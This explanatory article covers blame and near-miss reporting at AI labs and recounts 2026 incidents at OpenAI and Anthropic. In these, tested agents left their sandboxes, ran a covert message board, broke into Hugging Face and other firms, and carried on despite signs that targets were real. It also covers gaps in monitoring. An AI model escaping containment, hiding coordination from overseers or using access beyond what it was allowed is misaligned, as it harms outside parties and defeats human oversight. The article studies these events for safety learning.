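# Assigning blame for safety incidents at AI labs: individuals, organisations and near-miss reporting

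## What counts as an incident and what can be blamed

Assigning blame after a safety incident means deciding who or what was at fault and what should follow. AI labs, the companies that train and test large AI models, face this decision when a model gets into computer systems that should have been closed to it, or when a safety test goes wrong. A lab may find fault with an employee, an outside contractor, its own procedures and incentives, or the model. The choice affects safety as well as fairness, because staff may hide their next mistake if they expect punishment, but may go on taking risks with other people's safety if they never face any consequences.

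Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have argued for decades over what counts as an incident and what can be blamed, and most of the research comes from them. AI labs have much less experience, and the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the main cases for testing what other industries have learned.

### Incidents, near misses and two kinds of failure

- An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the work of building or testing one, causes harm or breaks a safety boundary. Suppose a lab's coding assistant deletes a customer's database while clearing out old files.
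- A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, through luck or timely action. Suppose an engineer gives a model under test a live password in place of a dummy one, notices an hour later, and cancels the password before the model has used it.
- A containment failure occurs when a model reaches systems that its test or training environment should have walled off. Suppose a model is meant to practise on a simulated company network, but a wrong setting leaves the internet open and the model connects to a real firm's server.
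- An evaluation failure occurs when a team sets up, runs or reads a safety test wrongly, so that the test causes harm or gives a false picture of the model. Suppose the software tools in a test of dangerous chemistry skills are broken, the model fails every task, and the team records it as harmless.

One event can fall under several of these terms. When the model connects to a real server, the connection is a containment failure. It is also an evaluation failure, because someone set up the test wrongly, and an incident, even if the server is unharmed, because the model crossed a boundary.

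Published definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as a type of incident, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Under the OECD's wording, a model that gets onto a stranger's server but damages nothing may be only a hazard. Two labs that had the same events in a year could therefore publish very different incident counts if they used different definitions.

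### Why near misses matter

PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety website, describes a nurse who gives a patient pills meant for his roommate. The patient notices the mistake, does not take the pills and alerts the nurse. A confused patient might have swallowed them. Because the nurse's act and the reasons for it are the same in both cases, safety researchers use the harmless one to learn about the harmful one.

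Near misses are also much more common than events that cause harm. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small's review of incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and other industries outside medicine, put them at 3 to 300 times as common. The range is probably so wide partly because the underlying studies define and count events in different ways. Even at the low end, an organisation gets several chances to find a weakness for each time it hurts someone. Barach and Small also held that the same patterns of causes precede both kinds of event, and that the outcome depends on whether anything intervenes in time. A near miss can therefore show how people recovered from a failure as well as how it began, a point made in the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004).

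Near misses can easily go unreported. An injured patient or a hacked company will usually come to light even if staff do not report it, but the person who made and corrected a mistake may be the only one who knows about a near miss. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, first-hand witnesses can describe the conditions that led to an event in a way nobody else can, and those details fade quickly. Sometimes witnesses do not think there is anything to describe. For example, surgical teams count their instruments and swabs to avoid leaving any inside the patient. Staff interviewed for *Safety Culture and Human Factors in Foreign Object Management in Surgery* said it is common practice not to file a report when a count is wrong but the team then finds the missing object, which to them "was not a 'near-miss'".

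The engineer with the live password is in the same position. If she says nothing, the lab may never learn that its tests can reach live passwords.

Woodier, in a doctoral thesis on near misses in healthcare and other industries, found limited evidence that learning from them has improved safety, even in industries where managing them is well established. There is a stronger case that near misses share causes with accidents than that collecting reports of them prevents accidents.

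### The person approach and the system approach

The standard vocabulary for arguments about blame comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article in the *British Medical Journal*, distinguishes a person approach to mistakes from a system approach. The person approach starts with the unsafe act of whoever was closest to the event and traces it to forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness. It tries to change people's behaviour through retraining, another written procedure, discipline or the threat of a lawsuit. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes even in the best organisations, treats those mistakes as consequences of underlying conditions, and tries to change those conditions. A lab taking the person approach would warn the engineer who handed over the live password, while a lab taking the system approach would find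 out why the live and dummy passwords were in the same file.

Reason objected that blaming individuals leaves the danger in place, because mishaps tend to recur in the same circumstances whoever is on duty, and the best people often make the worst mistakes. He also cited a finding from aircraft maintenance, where reviewers judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. That figure comes from one trade and is not an estimate for AI labs, but it suggests that a search for a culprit will rarely find someone who deserves blame. Reason still understood the appeal of blaming individuals. It is more satisfying than blaming an institution, it suits managers to separate an employee's act from the institution's responsibility, and in Britain at least it was legally more convenient.

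Reason divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes and rule violations) by people in direct contact with the system. Their effects are usually immediate and short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers have built into the system, and they can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, make errors more likely. Others leave a lasting gap in the defences, such as an alarm that staff have learned to distrust.

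He pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident usually needs holes in many slices to line up briefly. In the example of the model that reached a real server, the mistyped network setting is the active failure. The latent conditions might include a template that leaves internet access on by default, a checklist with no step for testing the connection, and a monitoring alert that goes to an inbox nobody reads. The main practical argument for the system approach is that an inspector could find conditions like these before an incident, whereas nobody can predict which engineer will mistype which setting.

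The system approach still allows people to be held responsible, and Reason thought it should. He wrote that the operators at Chernobyl "wrongly violated" procedures when they switched off successive safety systems. He also argued that people will report mistakes only under what he called a just culture, in which staff share an understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. Latent conditions also result from people's decisions, such as the choice of the template or the deadline, so tracing an accident back through the system may shift responsibility from the engineer to an executive.

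### How medicine turned to systems

Medicine held to the person approach for most of its history. In *Error in Medicine*, Leape (1994) argued that doctors are trained to strive for practice without mistakes, and so often have no good way of dealing with the mistakes they make. Hospitals relied on what Leape called the perfectibility model, the belief that properly trained and motivated staff would not err, and they enforced it with training and blame. If a nurse gave a drug to the wrong patient, the hospital would urge her to double-check next time, but would seldom look at her workload or at a dispensing process that depended on one tired person's final check. Leape urged medicine to borrow from psychology and engineering instead. The Institute of Medicine, an influential US advisory body, brought the argument to the public with *To Err is Human* (2000), first released in 1999, which extrapolated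 from two studies of hospital records to estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The report attributed the problem to good people working in bad systems, but added that people must still be vigilant and answer for their actions. A later review, *Five Years After to Err is Human*, credited the report with changing how people discussed medical error. A substantial minority of clinicians and the public still doubted the death figures, but few still doubted that preventable injuries were a serious problem.

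### Judging after the fact

Whoever reviews an incident knows how it ended, and the people they are judging did not. Psychologists have identified two distortions that follow.

Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable once it has happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff had students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Some accounts gave no outcome, while others ended by stating that one of the four had occurred, which was false for most of the students who read it. Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who read that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, across several accounts, students rated an outcome as more likely if they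 had read that it happened, by an average of about 11 percentage points. Replications have had mixed results, with FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, listing one success with 890 participants and two failures.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when the judge knows what the odds were. In the classic experiment, Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*) gave 20 students medical decisions together with all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to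 −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student saw both versions, some way apart, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, so the true effect may well be larger.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version, and found a larger effect of outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, the successful decision scored higher, at 1.71 to 0.96. Participants who read about a failure were also somewhat less inclined to think that most people would have made the same choice, which is a problem for any culpability test based on what a comparable colleague would have done.

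Professional reviewers can also be influenced by how badly a case turned out. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to assess 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28.

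Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, and an investigator at a lab often starts in that position. The investigator has less reason to rely on the outcome as logs and messages reveal what the decision-maker knew. If two engineers choose the same wrong setting and a colleague happens to catch one mistake before the test begins, a lab that disciplines only the other engineer is punishing bad luck. It also teaches the engineer whose mistake was caught that they were better off because nobody recorded it.

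### What a lab can blame

People usually think first of blaming a member of staff, because someone entered the setting or approved the test. A contractor that built the test environment or ran the evaluation is also easy to blame, because the lab can end the contract without changing its own practices. The organisation itself can be at fault through its deadlines, staffing and rewards, sometimes in ways its managers did not intend. For example, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents.

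The last candidate for blame is the model, which hospitals have had little reason to consider. Modern AI models work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, and a model can misread its situation or take a step that no one asked for. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of such incidents into system factors (how the developer trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (flaws in how it understood, decided or acted). The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but in their account it arises from the other two. One of their examples is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI tentatively traced the flattery to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

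"The model did it" may accurately describe an event, but it is a poor place to end an investigation. A lab can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, but people decided how to train it and what to connect it to. However, developers cannot foresee everything that training produces, so a model's misbehaviour does not always mean that someone was careless.

Nor do the candidates exclude one another. In the example of the real server, a contractor may have left the connection open, an employee may have skipped the check, managers may have allowed a day for work that needed a week, and the model may have carried on past signs that the server was real. How a lab divides the blame depends partly on what it wants from the exercise. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from past incidents from holding someone responsible for them, and note that reporting systems rarely manage both, because the prospect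 of a penalty puts people off reporting. Five views of how to assign blame strike that balance differently:

- Blame no one: investigators should look for causes in tools, procedures and working conditions, fix those, and assign no personal fault.
- Sort the acts: the organisation should use a fixed series of questions to separate honest errors from risky shortcuts and recklessness, and should console, coach or discipline accordingly.
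- Repair the harm: the organisation should find out who was hurt, including staff distressed by their own mistakes, what they need, and who must provide it.
- Hold individuals to account: people who act carelessly or recklessly should answer for it personally, however flawed the system around them.
- Hold the company and its leaders to account: the heaviest responsibility belongs to the firm and to the executives who set its deadlines, budgets and incentives.

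## What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies have published long accounts, which are the best available material for testing the five views of blame. However, the accounts are mostly the companies' own, and they cover what the models did in far more detail than what people decided.

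Both sets of incidents began with a common kind of test, in which a developer gives a model hacking exercises inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to find out whether it could help criminals. The developer also switches off some of the safeguards used in customers' versions, because they would hide what the model can do. That leaves the sandbox as the main protection for everyone outside it. OpenAI's models found ways out of theirs, while the sandbox around Anthropic's models was open from the start.

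### OpenAI: the sightings in May and June

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), released on August 26, gives the most detailed chronology. Agents turned a shared internal service for downloading software into a message board, used flaws in the service to reach the internet, and then used leaked passwords and further flaws to get into Hugging Face.

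On May 12, an agent in a training run sent the first message, asking the others for a missing file. By May 26, agents had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team it was, how its members interpreted what they saw, or whom they told.

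OpenAI therefore had a containment failure more than six weeks before the breach. In separate research, agents had also already found login keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and had used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July breach, and it is unclear whether the team knew about it.

Training continued meanwhile, and the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI released on the same day as the report, describes one training run that contributed to the model. The company later found in the run's records that attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had reinforced them. This may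 have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen the trend at the time, but pausing the training in late May to investigate might have led to a different model.

On June 27 a security tool flagged scanning activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents in the test were using the shared service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but OpenAI's account does not indicate that the responders knew this.

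### OpenAI: the restart and the breach

Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. Responders opened a security incident on July 5, and this time they found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone else controlled the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw that had given the agents control and built a new copy. OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's maker the next day.

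The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. The June responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it more than a month earlier, but the information had not reached the people who needed it.

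Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, after two days of work that would have been a quick and fairly thorough response to an ordinary break-in. But the repair fixed only the flaw that the agents had used, and the model left running was inclined to look for others. By July 8, agents had internet access again, along with a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the board over the next five days and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

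The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected some private data and many credentials. OpenAI did not notice. It had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the software on the records, it concluded that the software would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

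Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, responders traced a new alert about activity inside OpenAI's network to the ExploitGym test. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

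On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up OpenAI's server name. By then it had also brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21, eight weeks after the first sighting, and promised a technical report after a review overseen by the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

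### "Should" and "could"

OpenAI described its own failure differently in a blog post and a technical report published on the same day. In the blog post, it wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report has an almost identical sentence, but with "could" instead of "should".

"Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of nearly every accident, while "should" implies that the response fell short of some standard. OpenAI also admitted more plainly in the blog post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It did not say in either document which signals it meant or what the people who saw them ought to have done. The difference in wording may just be loose editing, but anyone deciding whether an employee was at fault would need to know which verb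 OpenAI stands by. They would also have to allow for hindsight bias in judging the June alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report less cautiously, as showing that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a shortened version of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a further passage from the story in which the employees said that no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's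 spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026).

The emails are consistent with OpenAI's later admission that its monitoring software was not running on the tests. They make it harder to attribute the whole episode to a judgement call by whoever was on duty on June 27, although they do not prove that the employees had foreseen this particular monitoring gap.

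### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It began the search on July 23, stopped all such tests the same day after finding transcripts that looked wrong, and had identified three incidents by July 24. On July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments were involved. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed in a longer report in September.

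Every test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

| Model | What it attacked | Damage | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Outside parties' systems, after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access; Anthropic's preliminary view was that the incident was no more severe than the others | Not yet analysed in depth in the September report |
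| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Any computer that installed a malicious package it had published in PyPI, a public software library | The package ran on 15 systems in about an hour; the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and carried on |
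| Internal research model | An unrelated company, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke into an internet-facing application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The incidents did less damage than the one at Hugging Face but went undetected for longer. Anthropic did not learn of the January incident for about seven months. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs in real time and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Any of these steps might have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner. Anthropic also thought clearer instructions might have helped, since none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

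Anthropic changed its view of the models' role in the incidents. In July, in a post that invoked blameless postmortems, it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches their developers' intentions). The models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. By September, Anthropic had run further experiments, restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. It found that the models had played down signs that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly, Mythos 5 most of all. The company regretted making strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they had written. The research model's decision to stop also began to look like luck, because it carried on attacking in most of the re-runs.

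Anthropic believed that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, even though the models had acted recklessly. The recklessness mattered only because people had left a connection open, but it made the resulting damage much worse.

### Irregular and the made-up company

Irregular waited for the customers concerned to comment before publishing its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The account concentrates on a test in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real business or website, but this time the check missed a little-known domain with the same name. Irregular attributed this to human error.

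The duplicate name would have done no harm on its own. The instructions gave the model the simulated company's internal addresses, and in the great majority of runs it kept to them. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain, which they could reach because internet access was on. This is close to a textbook case of Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens when several safeguards fail together. A check missed the domain, internet access should have been off, and nobody was reading the logs closely enough to notice.

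Irregular defends its monitoring by saying that such cases are very hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. The logs of a hacking test are also full of suspicious behaviour by design, so most warning software flags attacks that are part of the test along with real ones. The tests typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. These are reasonable explanations for why people missed an attack in progress, but not for why nobody tested the connection beforehand, which would not have required reading any logs.

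The two companies' accounts differ in places. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic wrote that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular may have been referring only to the duplicate name. Irregular also stressed that the models attacked the real domain without being told to, while Anthropic stressed that nothing in the prompts prohibited this. Both statements can be true, but each draws attention away from the company making it. SecurityWeek reported that Irregular also built the fourth test.

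Irregular said that the company-name problem involved "a few" of its customers, so the contractor's oversight affected other developers besides Anthropic. A lab that ended its contract with Irregular would still have needed a way to check the next contractor's environments.

### Disclosures since September

OpenAI kept finding more cases. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By late September it had notified dozens of outside parties about its models' activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some agents had got past access controls or used exposed credentials, others had posted unwanted material on websites, and some had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. That month OpenAI also disclosed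 that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, carried by Global News. OpenAI's running page of disclosures still described the Hugging Face case as the most severe it had identified.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information in a pattern of misconduct that broke its policies, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. Korbak said that the company had told him verbally that it dismissed him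 over how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied any foul play in those communications and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. OpenAI has not made its specific reasons public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished the three for breaching confidentiality or for doing their jobs.

Yang noted that Google and Meta have also each disclosed that powerful models got out of test environments and attacked outside computers without the company's knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left that case out of its September report and planned to assess it separately.

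### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI timed many of the agents' actions to the minute but covered its employees' decisions in a few sentences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Several facts that any fair assignment of blame would need are missing:

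- Late May: OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw the message board had any duty to report it, or whether the people running the training knew about it and chose to continue.
- June 27: the on-call staff "advised" that the test could go on, which suggests that someone else had the final say. OpenAI has not identified that person's role, or said whether the staff had the authority to stop the test themselves.
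- July 5 to 7: someone approved the restart. OpenAI has not said who did, what they had been told, or whether anyone had looked up the findings of June 27.

These details matter a great deal in judging the June decision. Because ExploitGym is a hacking test, the on-call staff may have thought an alert about scanning was a normal result of the test. If their instructions were to protect OpenAI's network and they saw no threat to it, many competent colleagues might have given the same advice. If they were told to stop any test in which agents crossed a boundary, the advice is much harder to defend, because they had already found the agents using the service as a stepping stone.

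There are some clues about who had authority. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which implies that the old rules were unclear, although OpenAI has not published the old rules. According to Yang's summary, employees told the New York Times that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions. This general division of work does not show that either of them knew about the alerts in June and July.

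Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and their review answered questions about the agents' behaviour. It could not fill the gap, because OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, which left out the late-May sighting, and OpenAI's own investigation process was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. The reviewers also said that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stood by their conclusions.

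OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the early signs. Some of the findings may stay private because OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers.

Anthropic and Irregular have not fully explained why the connection was open. Anthropic attributed it both to a "misunderstanding" between the companies and to a "misconfiguration" that neither knew about. A misunderstanding suggests that people had different ideas about how the environment should work, whereas a misconfiguration could be one engineer's wrong setting. Neither company has published the specification for the tests or said whose job it was to confirm that the environment was offline. METR may be able to find out, because its September agreement with Anthropic lets it speak to employees and lets them share confidential information.

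## Blaming no one and fixing the system

Only OpenAI's staff can supply most of the facts missing from its account, such as how the on-call responders interpreted the June alert and why someone thought it was safe to restart the tests. Supporters of blameless review argue that a company will learn such things only if people can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. After an incident, these supporters write a blameless postmortem, in which they look for causes in systems and assign no personal fault.

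### Why blame hides causes

John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made a well-known case for blameless review in a 2012 essay, which he reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Logs show which command an engineer ran, but not what she expected it to do or why she ignored a warning. An engineer who expects a reprimand has good reason to leave those details out. The company then cannot work out how the accident happened, which in Allspaw's view "all but guarantees" a repeat by the same engineer or another.

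Allspaw described blame as a cycle. When a company punishes an engineer after a failure, other engineers trust their managers less and stop talking openly about their work. Managers then know less about how people do the job, and engineers hear less about hidden weaknesses. This makes errors more likely, and after the next one the company punishes someone else.

Punishment also leaves the latent condition in place, as Reason pointed out. Lean Blog (2026), a management blog, adds that a company that fires the engineer loses the employee who now understands the failure best.

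Allspaw thought that blame rests on a belief in deterrence, and he quoted the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel on why deterrence fails. According to Hollnagel, people have accidents because they believe that the accident is impossible, that it has no connection with what they are doing, or that the goal is well worth the risk. The threat of punishment can do little about the first two beliefs, because the person sees no danger. It might deter someone who has noticed a risk and accepted it, and the case for blaming no one is weakest there, as the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost have argued about medicine. Allspaw accepted that there is a line between appropriate and inappropriate behaviour, but he thought that managers could not draw it without the engineers who do the work.

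He argued that blameless review still holds people accountable, because Etsy expected engineers who had made a mistake to explain it to the rest of the company and help design the fix.

### A blameless postmortem, step by step

Google describes its procedure in two chapters called *Postmortem Culture*, one in its book *Site Reliability Engineering* and one in a companion workbook. The steps below roughly follow those chapters and Allspaw's essay, using the example of the imaginary model that reached a real company's server because of a mistyped network setting.

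1. Decide in advance which events need a review. Google's common triggers include any loss of data, an outage beyond a set threshold and a failure of monitoring. A lab could add any unplanned internet access. Under such a rule, the OpenAI team that saw forbidden internet access in late May would have had to write it up, whatever they thought it meant.
2. Build a timeline. One person owns the document, but everyone involved contributes to it. The timeline might show that an engineer entered the setting on Monday, the test began on Tuesday, and a colleague noticed the connection on Wednesday.
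3. Record what each person knew at each moment. Allspaw wanted engineers to describe what they did, what they saw happen, what they expected and what they had assumed. The engineer might have assumed that the template blocked internet access because an older version did. Writing this down also helps reviewers to resist hindsight bias, since it shows how the situation looked before anyone knew the outcome.
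4. Look for contributing causes. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, and then find out why that information was wrong or incomplete. In this case they would ask why the template had changed and why nobody had told the engineer.
5. Assign the fixes. Each one needs an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify. "Take more care with network settings" would fail on the last point, whereas "stop any test from starting if it can reach an outside address" would pass.
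6. Review the document and share it. Senior engineers check whether the analysis went deep enough and whether the fixes have the right priority. The company then circulates the document as widely as it can, so that other teams can look for the same weakness.

Google's workbook describes a real incident in which software was retiring a rack of servers, which involved erasing their disks. A later step failed, so staff ran the process again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and because of a bug the software treated an empty list as an instruction to erase every machine of that type. Within minutes, it had wiped all such machines worldwide. Few users noticed, because other servers took over the work.

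The workbook contrasts a bad review of this event with a good one. In the bad review, the writer held one engineer solely responsible, used the phrase "careless ignorance" and proposed making humans "less error-prone". In the good one, the writers proposed limiting how many servers a single operation could affect and adding an alert for when too many machines disappeared. Google had a similar incident three years later and reported, without giving figures, that the earlier fixes had greatly reduced its extent.

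### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic had a chance to apply these ideas on March 31, 2026, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the release exposed around 500,000 lines. Anthropic had apparently uploaded the original code to a public software library along with the version that customers run. The leak was mainly a commercial embarrassment, but it is a rare public example of how people at an AI lab talk about a colleague's mistake.

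Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that "it's never an individual's fault", according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. He attributed the leak to a manual step in the release process and said his team had already improved the automation and would improve it further. Lean Blog reported that nobody lost their job and that Cherny said the company still fully trusted the person involved.

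Anthropic's spokesperson instead called the leak a packaging issue "caused by human error". Both explanations can be true, but "human error" suggests that the person should have been more careful, while Cherny's version identifies something to change. A security researcher told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the ordinary release process let the code out, and another employee could easily have made the same mistake.

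Nolan also noted that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic withdrew the software and took the code down, but it is unclear whether it changed its release process at the time or whether the two leaks had the same cause. If they did, the weakness went unfixed for 13 months. That would support the view that mistakes recur until someone fixes the system, but it would also mean that someone at Anthropic had failed to fix it. Google advises teams with repeat incidents to ask whether fixes are taking too long and whether new features are taking priority over reliability, which are reasonable questions about a product growing as fast as Claude Code was.

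### Anthropic's changing explanation

In its July report on the break-ins, Anthropic invoked blameless review and wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a sensible way to avoid a dispute with its contractor, Irregular, that might have delayed repairs, but it does not establish who was at fault.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents twice in six weeks. In July, it attributed them to an operational failure. On August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, the company attributed the incidents to misaligned models and said that its wish to disclose them quickly had limited the first analysis.

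The July explanation relied on the causes that were easiest to see. Anthropic could confirm within days that the internet connection was open. It also accepted what the models had written about being in a simulation, much as a blameless reviewer would accept an engineer's account. But the reviewer trusts the engineer because she has nothing to fear from being honest. That reason does not apply to a model, whose written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. When Anthropic later tested new monitoring software on the records, the software also relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and it missed the incident.

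Anthropic could at least check the models' accounts in ways that aren't possible with a person's. Besides re-running the incidents, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

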